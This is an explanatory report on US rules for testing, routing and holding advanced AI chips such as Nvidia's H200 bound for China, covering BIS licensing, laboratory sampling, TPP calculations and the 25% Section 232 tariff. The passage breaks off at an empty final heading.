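# Testing, routing and custody requirements for AI chips

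## How AI chips travel and which laws reach them

An AI chip is a processor designed for the large parallel calculations used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs the chips that dominate the market, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, produces them. Since 2022 the US government has restricted which foreign buyers may obtain the most powerful chips. More recently it has begun to regulate what happens to a chip on its way to a permitted buyer and after it arrives. A custody rule is a legal requirement of this kind that specifies who inspects a chip, what route it takes, or who holds it and where.

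The main working example is *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of sensitive goods. The rule, in effect since 15 January 2026, gives Chinese buyers a way to obtain Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell line, and products of similar or lower power. The exporter still needs a licence, an independent American laboratory must test the chips on US soil, and the shipment to China must start from the United States. Because the chips are made in Asia, they must first be imported into the United States, where they face a 25% tariff.

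### From California to the data centre

An Nvidia chip starts as a layout file that the company's engineers send to TSMC. Under US law, sending the file is already an export, because BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines exports to include technology as well as goods. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts. A government could try to stop a chip at this first step by refusing a licence for the design data.

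TSMC then builds the circuits on silicon wafers in Taiwan. Very few factories can do this for advanced AI chips, so they are a good place for a check. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) issued a rule on the due diligence that chip fabricators and packaging firms owe. When such a firm wants to ship an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that the chip is a controlled data-centre processor unless the firm shows otherwise. The presumption is meant to catch designers who order a powerful chip under an innocent description. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule of 19 November 2026, removed some of the ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is in a country that faces a licence requirement.

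In the next step, packaging, TSMC or a specialist firm joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea. This is the first stage at which the chip has the properties that US rules measure, such as computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory. An inspector could in principle test it at the packaging plant, but the January 2026 rule puts the test much later, in the United States, shortly before export.

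Other companies in Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere mount the finished chips on boards, often eight to a board for the H200, and build the boards into servers. Control gets harder from here because the supply chain, until now a handful of factories, spreads out to assemblers, distributors, resellers and cloud companies, any of which can send a server somewhere new. Customs officers can hold a shipment where it leaves a country, changes planes or arrives, provided they know what is in it.

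Once the server is running in a data centre, the exporting government has to work through the owner or get inspectors into the building. US law authorises BIS to make checks abroad before it grants a licence and after shipment, but its officials must respect the host country's laws as far as possible. A host government that objects can make a visit very difficult.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

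BIS claims authority over everything physically inside the United States, including cargo that is passing through or sitting in a free-trade zone. It also claims authority over US-origin goods wherever they are, and over foreign-made goods in which controlled American content exceeds a set share of the value, 25% for most destinations. An H200 that has never left Taiwan may fall outside all three categories, because it is outside the United States, comes from a foreign factory and may contain few American parts.

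The foreign direct product rule closes that gap. It covers products based on the tools and knowledge used to make them, wherever they are made. For AI chips, BIS applies two tests, and the rule covers an item only if it meets both.

One concerns the product, which must be on the US control list as an advanced computing chip, or as a computer or component that contains one. It must also derive from American technology in one of two ways. Either it is the direct product of listed US technology or software, or it is made by a plant, or by a single essential machine within a plant, that is itself the direct product of such technology. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, as they stood in November 2024, include testing equipment among the essential machines. A chip that Nvidia designed in California qualifies easily. The Compute Law Blog gives the example of a chip that TSMC makes using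 American circuit-design software, which also qualifies.

The other test is the chip's destination. In the 2024 text, the chip had to be bound for certain listed countries, or for a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China). In January 2025 BIS widened the test to cover any destination worldwide. The status of that change was uncertain for the next year and a half because BIS had stopped enforcing the regulatory package that contained it. The November 2026 rule repealed most of the package but kept the worldwide reach, a step that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls a major development.

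US jurisdiction over a chip does not by itself create a licence requirement. An H200 shipped from Taiwan to a French company is under US jurisdiction but ordinarily needs no licence from BIS. A licence becomes necessary because of the destination, the buyer or the use. Worldwide jurisdiction lets BIS add such a requirement later, for a new country or use, without first having to establish that the chips fall under its rules.

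The United States enforces its reexport rules more through pressure on companies than through controls at borders. According to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)*, a foreign firm that breaks the rules risks civil penalties and the loss of its right to receive American exports. Losing American exports is the more serious threat to a chip factory full of American equipment, but it matters much less to a small trading company recently formed to buy servers. Complying with US law doesn't exempt a firm from local law, so a Taiwanese exporter must also comply with Taiwan's.

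### Three movements, three permissions

US law distinguishes between moving a chip out of the United States, moving it from one foreign country to another, and transferring it between parties within one foreign country. If the law covered only exports, a buyer could lawfully take delivery in one place and then send the chips elsewhere. According to BIS guidance, American-made goods stay under US rules however many times they change hands. The foreign direct product rule, which now applies worldwide, keeps chips from Taiwan under US rules in much the same way.

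The January 2026 rule treats the same chip differently depending on these categories. BIS reviews some applications case by case, judging each on its facts with no starting presumption. It reviews others under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses them unless there is a special reason to approve.

| Movement | Legal meaning | Example with an H200 | BIS policy for China since January 2026 |
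|---|---|---|---|
| Export | Shipment out of the United States | From a US laboratory to a data centre in Shanghai | Case-by-case review, if the applicant meets the rule's conditions |
| Reexport | Shipment from one foreign country to another | From Taiwan or Malaysia to the same data centre | Presumption of denial |
| In-country transfer | Change of end user or end use within one foreign country | From the Shanghai buyer to another Chinese company | Presumption of denial |

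BIS groups direct shipments from Taiwan, technically "exports from abroad", with reexports. It will therefore normally refuse to let chips go straight from the factory to the customer, but may allow them to go through the United States. A stopover elsewhere does not change the category. The law treats chips sent from California to Shanghai through Singapore as an export to China.

Licensing also depends on who owns the buyer. Since November 2023 a licence requirement has applied to companies headquartered in China, Macau and the other embargoed countries wherever they operate, and CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS reaffirmed it on 31 May 2026. The January rule keeps the presumption of denial for such companies outside China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI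 Chips Destined for China* (2026) says, for example, that BIS would still refuse a sale to a customer in Singapore with a Chinese parent. This has the odd result that a Chinese firm has a better chance of a licence for H200s in Shanghai, where American officials have least access, than for the same chips in Singapore. BIS does not explain this, though one effect is to keep the permitted trade on a single route that it can watch.

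### Testing, routing and holding

Custody rules come in three kinds. A testing rule specifies who must examine a chip and what the examination must establish. A routing rule requires the chip to pass through certain places, or leave from one, before it reaches the buyer. A holding rule requires the chip to stay under the control of a party subject to a particular country's courts and regulators, even while the chip operates elsewhere.

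The January 2026 rule contains the first two. For holding, the November 2026 rule is a clear example. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if the seller reports the transaction. Of two identical servers in neighbouring buildings outside Kuala Lumpur, one may have needed a licence and the other not, depending on who owns them. This would probably draw data-centre business in those five countries towards American operators.

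A plain sales ban is simpler than custody rules. It determines whether a buyer may have the product, and the regulator needs only to refuse a prohibited sale and has no further interest in a lawful one once it is complete. Custody rules impose duties before and after a sale that the government is willing to permit. This makes them useful to a government that wants to allow some trade, but they depend on continuing evidence, such as certificates, shipping records and reports from the buyer.

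A performance limit restricts chips by their specifications, regardless of route or owner. The usual American measure is total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. An H200 carries out about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,840 (990 × 16). The January rule admits chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second; the H200's bandwidth is 4,800. Manufacturers have an incentive to design chips that fall just below such limits, so BIS admitted only models already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.

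In practice, the requirements depend on each other. The laboratory test is meant to confirm that chips are within the performance limit, and routing them through the United States brings them to the laboratory. Neither affects a chip that a smuggler buys in a third country and takes into China by another route.

### From the 2022 controls to the rule of January 2026

BIS announced its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The controls combined a performance limit with a licence requirement for China. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) recounts that they cut Chinese buyers off from Nvidia's A100. A second round, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), followed in October 2023 and covered more chips. Nvidia responded by designing the H20 processor to fit under the new limits.

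In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. BIS repealed most of it in November 2026.

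US policy on chip sales to China changed direction more than once. The administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and let them resume in July, and the government then said it would take a 15% fee on them. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200. BIS presented the matching rule on 13 January 2026 in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The White House announced the 25% tariff on 14 January, and the rule took effect on 15 January. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, reasoning that more companies would apply once refusal was no longer likely.

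### What the US government says it wants

Officials' most common stated aim is to prevent diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user its licence does not allow. BIS justified the licence requirement for the five additional countries by citing their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". In its press statement on the same rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS also expresses concern about Chinese companies that use chips in third countries over a network without taking delivery of any.

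A second aim is to stay ahead in computing. The January rule refers to maintaining American "technological superiority" and limits the total computing power of a given chip exported to China and Macau to half of what US customers have received of that chip. Exporters must also certify that Chinese orders will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. These conditions slow the growth of Chinese computing relative to American computing but do not stop it, and the cap rises as US sales of the chip grow.

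The tariff is meant to raise revenue. Morgan Lewis notes that the president tied it to the earlier promise to allow H200 sales in return for 25% of the proceeds. Chips imported for American data centres, research and several other domestic uses are exempt, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported.

Official papers describe the wish to keep foreign buyers dependent on American products only in softer terms. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, said in January that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", and the November press statement mentions the global adoption of American technology. Presumably the reasoning is that a company that has built its data centres around Nvidia's hardware and trained its engineers on Nvidia's software will find it costly to change supplier. But the strategy works only while customers trust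 the supply to continue, and Chinese buyers saw Washington stop H20 sales and restart them within three months.

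## Laboratory testing before export

The laboratory test is the only hands-on examination that the January 2026 rule requires, and it is meant to confirm that each shipment of chips performs as the exporter described. The test is a good way to establish which model is being shipped, though a company like Nvidia has little reason to send the wrong one. It does not affect what happens to the chips in China.

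### From application to certificate

The exporter's licence application must give BIS the chip's TPP, its memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of its connections to other chips, the amount of memory in its package and the power it draws at peak performance. If the specifications have changed since the model went on sale, the exporter must explain why. The exporter must also confirm that a qualified laboratory will review every shipment. If the exporter provides neither the required certification nor a commitment to submit it before export, BIS reviews the application under the presumption of denial.

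The exporter chooses the laboratory and gives its name and American address to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before export. BIS requires the laboratory to have its headquarters in the United States and to do the testing on US customs territory. No company may control the laboratory if that company or its ultimate parent is based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. A Japanese or European owner would not disqualify it. The laboratory may hold no financial stake in the exporter, the ultimate consignee (the party abroad named in the licence as the final recipient) or anyone else in the transaction, and it may earn nothing from the export except its testing fee. It must also have the expertise to check the exporter's figures.

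These conditions exclude a laboratory that would profit directly from the sale, but the fee creates a conflict of interest. The exporter picks the laboratory, pays it and can use a different one next time, so a laboratory that fails shipments may lose business. BIS could have avoided this by assigning laboratories itself. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that laboratories "must be free from any ties to manufacturers or suppliers", which is stricter than the binding conditions. For example, a laboratory that does other paid work for Nvidia has a tie to a supplier but may have no financial stake in a given export.

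The rule does not require a laboratory to get government approval in advance, although *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes government certification as a condition. Instead, BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, for example by a letter to an exporter or a notice on its website. Exporters who use that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they notify BIS of a qualified replacement. The rule includes no procedure for contesting the decision and does not specify what happens to chips the laboratory has already certified. Still, exporters have a reason to avoid a careless laboratory, because its disqualification would delay their applications.

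After the test, the laboratory sends its certificate to the exporter rather than to BIS. The exporter must then submit it through BIS's online licensing system before the chips leave. BIS plans to check exporters' claims routinely, by any method it thinks appropriate. Because the exporter makes the formal certification to BIS, it bears much of the legal risk if the figures are wrong. The law firm ArentFox Schiff expects applications only from exporters with "the courage and wherewithal to apply" (*BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, 2026).

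### The four measurements

The laboratory must check four of the exporter's figures. Besides TPP they are:

- **Total DRAM bandwidth:** how fast the processor exchanges data with all of its working memory, in gigabytes per second.
- **Interconnect bandwidth:** how fast it exchanges data with everything outside its package, such as neighbouring chips in the same server.
- **Copackaged DRAM capacity:** how much memory sits in the same package as the processor.

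Only TPP and total DRAM bandwidth have legal limits. A designer cannot avoid the bandwidth limit by moving memory out of the package, because BIS counts every link to memory.

For interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity, the laboratory only compares the chip with the exporter's application. Nvidia lists 141 gigabytes of memory for the H200, a 900-gigabyte-per-second link to other Nvidia chips and a 128-gigabyte-per-second connection to the rest of the server. The two connections add up to an interconnect bandwidth of 1,028 gigabytes per second. A chip with twice the memory could also qualify if the exporter declared the amount and the chip met the other conditions.

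A chip passes if each measurement is "at or below" the declared figure, so an exporter could make the test easier to pass by declaring higher figures. The obligation to explain any change in specifications discourages this, and BIS can compare the application with the manufacturer's public data sheet. A data sheet should normally exist because the rule allows only models already on sale in the United States.

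### Calculating TPP

The full definition of TPP appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic. The formula doubles this count because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so the data-sheet speed can usually be used in place of the doubled count.

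Most AI chips can work at several bit lengths, and BIS uses whichever gives the highest TPP. Many chips can also run faster by skipping some of the zeros in a block of numbers, a technique called sparsity. Manufacturers often advertise this higher speed, but BIS counts only the "dense" speed, which is the speed without sparsity.

Nvidia's data sheet for the H200 (2023) lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with a footnote that the figure assumes sparsity. TPP is calculated from the dense speed, which is half that, or 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, and the 16-bit figures give the same result. Someone who overlooked the footnote would calculate 31,664 and wrongly conclude that the H200 was far over the limit.

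AMD lists its MI325X, the other chip BIS names as an example, at 2,614.9 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia (2026) lists a server with eight Blackwell B200 chips at 72,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second and 64,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. That is 9,000 trillion operations and 8,000 gigabytes per second for each chip.

| Chip | Dense speed × bit length | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (limit 6,500) | Below both limits? |
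|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 × 8 | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 9,000 × 4 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 reaches about three quarters of both the TPP limit and the bandwidth limit. The MI325X comes within 0.4% of the TPP limit, which suggests that BIS set the limit to include it. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) likewise describes the rule as narrowly tailored to these two products. The B200 exceeds the TPP limit by 71% and the bandwidth limit by 23%, so applications for it stay under the presumption of denial. Fenwick's *BIS Opens the Door to Increasing AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) confirms this for Blackwell chips generally. The B200's successor, the B300, exceeds the TPP limit by even more, with a TPP of 54,000 based on Nvidia's figure of 108,000 trillion dense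 4-bit operations per second for eight chips.

A laboratory can easily tell an H200 from a B200, which has more than twice the computing power. The MI325X is a harder case because it runs at 2,100 megahertz, and a version running at 2,109 would be over the limit.

A laboratory probably could not settle such a close case by running the chip. TPP is a theoretical peak, which BIS assumes to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in its manuals or brochures. Real programs rarely keep every circuit busy, so the laboratory will nearly always measure a lower speed, and a lower speed passes. To find out whether the chip could run faster than it did in the test, the laboratory would have to establish how many processing units are active and whether the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, is limiting its speed. Under the rule, the laboratory chooses its own method.

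### Testing a sample

BIS allows the laboratory to test a representative sample from each batch instead of every chip. The laboratory chooses the sample, so the exporter cannot pick out a few good chips to be tested. BIS does not specify the sample size or how certain the result must be. The law firm Covington (2026) also refers to a "representative subset" without giving a number.

The chance that a random sample includes a bad chip depends mostly on how many bad chips there are. Suppose a batch of 10,000 contains 100 bad chips, meaning ones that exceed the declared specifications, and the laboratory tests 300 at random. The first chip it picks is good with probability 9,900/10,000. If so, the second is good with probability 9,899/9,999, and so on down to 9,601/9,701 for the last. Multiplying all 300 fractions gives about 0.047, the chance that the laboratory misses every bad chip. It therefore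 finds at least one about 95% of the time.

If only 10 chips in the batch are bad, the same sample finds at least one about 26% of the time, and the chance falls to 3% if only one is bad. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of 10 bad chips, the laboratory would have to test about 2,600. A larger batch makes little difference if the proportion of bad chips stays the same. In a batch of 100,000 with 1% bad chips, a sample of 300 still finds at least one about 95% of the time, though 1% of that batch is 1,000 chips.

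A much smaller sample is enough when the whole batch is one model. Every H200 has the same design, which fixes its theoretical peak performance. If an exporter filled a shipment with the wrong model, the first chip tested would reveal it. Even if only half the chips were wrong, five tests would find at least one of them 97% of the time. Manufacturing faults are unlikely to matter because they generally make a chip slower, and the rule permits slower chips.

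Small samples fail when someone has deliberately hidden a few chips among many, and mounting H200s eight to a board makes this worse. In the example, the 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 boards, and the 100 bad ones could sit together on just 13. A laboratory might find it convenient to test 38 complete boards, or 304 chips, but it would have only about a 33% chance of including a bad board. Testing one chip from each of 300 different boards would raise the chance of finding a bad chip to about 97%, yet either sample could be described as "representative".

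Hiding a few chips wouldn't gain a smuggler much, though. By TPP, 10 B200s equal about 23 H200s, a negligible addition to a shipment of 10,000. If a smuggler hid 10 in each of ten shipments, the laboratory would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. A few chips would be worth the risk mainly to a buyer who wanted to study the design.

### Performance, security and what happens later

The rule requires testing to confirm the chip's "technical capabilities and functions", and all four listed measurements concern performance. No provision directs the laboratory to inspect the firmware, look for hidden circuits or check whether an outsider could take control of the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) overstated the test's scope in its press release, which said independent testing would verify the product's "performance and security".

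The word "functions" might cover some security features. The H200 supports confidential computing, which protects data while the chip is processing it. If an exporter described that feature in its application, the laboratory would arguably have to confirm that it works, but the rule doesn't require exporters to describe security features. The press office may have merged the test with a separate condition, which requires the exporter to describe the physical security at the buyer's premises. A laboratory in the United States can't check that. A certificate of computing speed also wouldn't help a Chinese buyer answer its own government's questions about the security of Nvidia chips.

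The test also cannot identify who will use the chips or for what, because an H200 has the same TPP in a university as in a weapons laboratory. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that two approved buyers had empty offices, unknown addresses and ties to sanctioned military suppliers. Chips bound for either company could have passed every measurement.

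The laboratory's certificate does little to help trace a chip. The rule does not require the laboratory to record serial numbers or seal the crates, so someone could swap chips on the way to the airport and the certificate would still appear correct. An inspector who found an H200 in an unlicensed data centre a year later could not tell from the certificate which shipment it came from. Recording the identity of every chip would probably be cheaper than measuring the speed of a few hundred. It would also expose a mixed batch more reliably than testing a sample, as long as nobody had tampered with the chips' identifiers.

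### Laboratories, cost and delay

There appears to be no public record of which laboratories have tested chips for China, what they charged or how long they took. BIS did not estimate the cost of testing when it issued the rule. It expected a "minimal" increase in exporters' reporting work, which covers submitting the results but not obtaining them. The rule was exempt from the usual public comment period, when laboratories and exporters might have raised questions about cost and time.

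Laboratory testing seems to have started slowly. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported testimony to Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" so far. A month later, Moon's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each. If those chips were exported under the January rule, a laboratory should have reviewed shipments totalling about 20,000 chips by then.

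Testing need not take long. A laboratory with a single eight-chip server could test a sample of 300 H200s in 38 rounds. Running all 300 at once would require a small data centre, since each chip draws up to 700 watts and the total would be 210 kilowatts plus cooling. The measurements are standard, and unpacking and mounting the chips would probably take longer than running them. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) calculates that the rule would allow Nvidia to ship at most 850,000 H200s. If Nvidia shipped that many in batches of 10,000, testing 300 from each batch would require 25,500 tests. That would be substantial business for a laboratory, but the cost to Nvidia would almost certainly be small compared with a 25% tariff on every chip.

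### Whether the test is a formality

Many observers think the test exists mainly to bring the chips into the United States. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) write that BIS routed the chips through an American laboratory so that the government could collect its tariff. They expect the success of the controls to depend on whether anyone can audit them in China. The EA Forum essay calls the arrangement an "ingenious, but legally dubious" way to collect the fee.

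The design of the test gives this view some support. The two chips that BIS names are well known and have published specifications, and their makers would risk a great deal by misdescribing them. If the only aim were to confirm performance, a laboratory in Taiwan could do the testing. BIS has not explained why it has to take place in the United States. The government also appears to want the trade to move quickly. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Their account concerns licences, however, and is not evidence that any laboratory has tested chips inadequately.

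By contrast, Willkie Farr & Gallagher accepts the test's stated purpose, which is to ensure that only chips within the technical limits leave the country. Analysts at CNAS, a Washington think tank, call the test both an independent layer of verification and a possible way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports. They describe the rule's safeguards as "almost entirely unenforceable", but their detailed criticism concerns the buyers' promises and the conditions on American supply, and they identify no flaw in the test itself. Testing in the United States also has practical advantages, since BIS officials can visit a laboratory without asking a foreign government and US courts can punish a laboratory that lies.

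The sceptics are probably right about why the test takes place where it does. Testing an H200 that Nvidia itself sells mostly confirms what is already known. The test is more useful when the exporter is a little-known distributor whose stock has passed through several hands. It would also matter more if the United States began to allow exports of weakened Blackwell chips. A weakened chip can have the same circuits as the full version with some of them switched off, and a laboratory would then have to determine whether the buyer could switch them back on.

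## Sending chips through the United States

Two conditions in the January 2026 rule together effectively require exporters to ship H200s through the United States, though the rule does not explicitly order it. The Bureau of Industry and Security offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and the laboratory must test the chips within US customs territory. An exporter who wants a realistic chance of a licence must therefore first import the chips from Taiwan.

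At that point the government can charge an import duty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the White House said it would collect President Trump's 25%, announced in December 2025, as a tariff when the chips arrived from Taiwan. Fritz (2026), in *The Import Tariff That Acts Like an Export Tax*, divides the arrangement into three parts: a licence requirement that the government can relax, an American test that forces the detour, and a tariff that raises money from it.

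### Which chips pay the tariff

President Trump imposed the tariff by proclamation on 14 January 2026. The proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product once the Commerce Secretary finds that they threaten national security. The Secretary found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. He recommended an immediate 25% tariff on a very narrow group of AI chips, with broader tariffs to follow after trade negotiations.

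The duty applies to a product that meets two conditions. It must fall under one of three headings in the US tariff schedule: 8471.50 (processing units for computers), 8471.80 (other computer units) or 8473.30 (computer parts and accessories). It must also be, or contain, a logic chip in one of two performance bands.

| TPP | Memory bandwidth in GB/s | Chip in the band |
|---|---|---|
| Above 14,000 and below 17,500 | Above 4,500 and below 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
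| Above 20,800 and below 21,100 | Above 5,800 and below 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

Gastelum (2026), in *The Same Chip, 25 Percent or Zero*, an article for a customs brokerage, points out that each band has an upper limit as well as a lower one. The Blackwell B200 is too powerful for either band, so the tariff doesn't apply to it. The tariff also doesn't apply to Nvidia's older H100, which has the same TPP as the H200 but a memory bandwidth of only about 3,350 gigabytes per second. Because the H100 is still within the limits of the export rule, an exporter could apparently send H100s to China through an American laboratory without paying the 25%.

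The law firm White & Case, in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, concludes from the bands and the exemptions that the tariff is aimed at H200s and MI325Xs on their way to China. A government that wanted to reduce imports of advanced chips in general would be unlikely to draw the bands this way.

The duty also depends on the form in which the chips arrive. Gastelum notes that the usual heading for bare integrated circuits is not on the list. However, an H200 normally travels on a module or board, which customs would probably class as a computer part. A complete server can also fall under one of the three headings, and its importer would then owe 25% on the whole machine, including the cooling, cables and ordinary processors. Exporters therefore have a reason to bring in boards alone and leave final assembly to a factory in China.

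Under U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026), the extra 25% tariff applies even to a board from Mexico that qualifies for a preferential rate under a trade agreement. However, products subject to this tariff are exempt from most of the other tariffs the administration has introduced since 2025, including those on steel, aluminium and copper.

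### Exemptions for American use

Importers pay no tariff on chips for use in American data centres, startups or public bodies, for repairs or research in the United States, or for most consumer and industrial products there. The Commerce Secretary can exempt other uses that strengthen the American supply chain. Each exempt use has its own tariff heading, and importers claim the exemption by filing under that heading.

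The exemption for data centres covers only large facilities, because the proclamation's annex defines a US data centre as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. A large company that put H200s into a 20-megawatt building might owe the duty unless it could claim another exemption, such as the one for research.

White & Case found no instructions on how importers should prove their claims. For older tariff exemptions that depend on how goods are used, customs requires records of what the importer did with them. EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) advises companies to prepare such records and to keep exempt stock separate. An importer that claimed American use and later sent the chips to China would be taking a risk, because its export licence application would contradict its import papers.

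The exemptions may not last. The proclamation gave the Commerce Secretary until 1 July 2026 to report on the market for data-centre chips, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reported in late August that the government had not published the review. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has talked of a broad semiconductor tariff that would exempt companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

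An agreement with Taiwan gives an idea of how this could work. Under it, a Taiwanese company building an American chip plant could import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of duty during construction, according to the National Law Review's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual-Track Approach to Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026).

### Can goods in transit avoid the duty?

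Goods that only pass through a country can usually avoid its import duties, and US customs law provides several ways to do so. The best known is drawback, a refund of nearly all the duty on goods that the importer later exports. The proclamation rules out drawback, so an exporter who pays the tariff on an H200 cannot recover any of it when the chip is shipped to China.

Companies can also use a foreign trade zone, a supervised site where they may store or process foreign goods before formally importing them. They normally pay no duty on goods that leave a zone for another country. The proclamation requires covered chips to enter a zone in "privileged foreign status", which fixes their tariff classification on arrival. This stops a company from reducing the duty by building the chips into a product with a lower tariff rate.

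The status requirement alone, though, would not impose the duty on a chip that went from Taiwan to a zone and then to China, because the duty is due only on "entry for consumption", the customs term for releasing goods into the domestic market. The export rule seems to close this gap. It requires the laboratory to do its testing inside US customs territory, and US law treats the zones as outside that territory for most tariff purposes. A test in a zone would therefore probably not count.

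The remaining possibilities involve a bond, a financial guarantee that the importer gives customs in place of the duty. Goods can cross the country under bond, or wait in a bonded warehouse, and leave without entering for consumption. The proclamation taxes goods that an importer withdraws from a warehouse for consumption but does not mention withdrawal for export. A laboratory could not test sealed goods in transit, but testing in a bonded warehouse may be possible.

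There is also a programme for temporary imports, which admits goods free of duty if the importer will process them and export them within a year. Customs can extend this to three years. The proclamation leaves the programme's usual terms in place. They exclude goods imported for sale, and it is debatable whether that covers chips that already have a buyer in China. The bond would also be expensive, since U.S. Customs and Border Protection generally sets it at twice the estimated duty.

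There appears to be no public ruling on whether an exporter could use a bonded warehouse or a temporary import to avoid the tariff on chips bound for China. Law firms that have written about the tariff generally expect importers to pay it. Even if customs accepted such an arrangement, the company might still lose its licence, because BIS has discretion over each application and the president announced the 25% as part of the deal. That risk probably deters Nvidia more than customs law does.

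### The duty on 100,000 chips

If an importer brings 100,000 H200s into the United States at an assumed customs value of $30,000 each, the shipment is worth $3 billion and the 25% duty is $750 million. One large customer could order roughly that many chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips for each Chinese company. At the same customs value, the duty on the about 20,000 chips that had reportedly reached China by August would have been $150 million.

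The importer of record, the company responsible for the customs entry, owes the duty. This company might be Nvidia, a server maker or a distributor. The contract with the buyer determines who bears the cost. On a $30,000 chip, Nvidia would keep $22,500 if it absorbed the duty, or the buyer would pay $37,500 if Nvidia added it to the bill. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) reports that Nvidia has acknowledged it might be unable to pass on an earlier charge on its H20 chips.

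The customs value may be well below the price the Chinese buyer pays. US law normally starts from the price in a sale for export to the United States. A contract between Nvidia and a buyer in Shanghai is a sale to China, so customs might use the price Nvidia paid its manufacturers in Asia instead. Customs would then add the value of any parts Nvidia supplied to the manufacturers free of charge. It would not add design work done in the United States, which accounts for much of an H200's value.

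The table shows how much this could matter for a chip that sells for $30,000. The two lower customs values are only illustrations.

| Customs value per chip | Duty per chip | Duty on 100,000 chips | Duty as a share of the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $7,500 | $750 million | 25% |
| $20,000 | $5,000 | $500 million | 17% |
| $10,000 | $2,500 | $250 million | 8% |

President Trump promised the United States 25% of the sales, but the tariff yields that share only in the first case. There seems to be no public record of the values importers have declared.

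### From a share of H20 sales to a tariff

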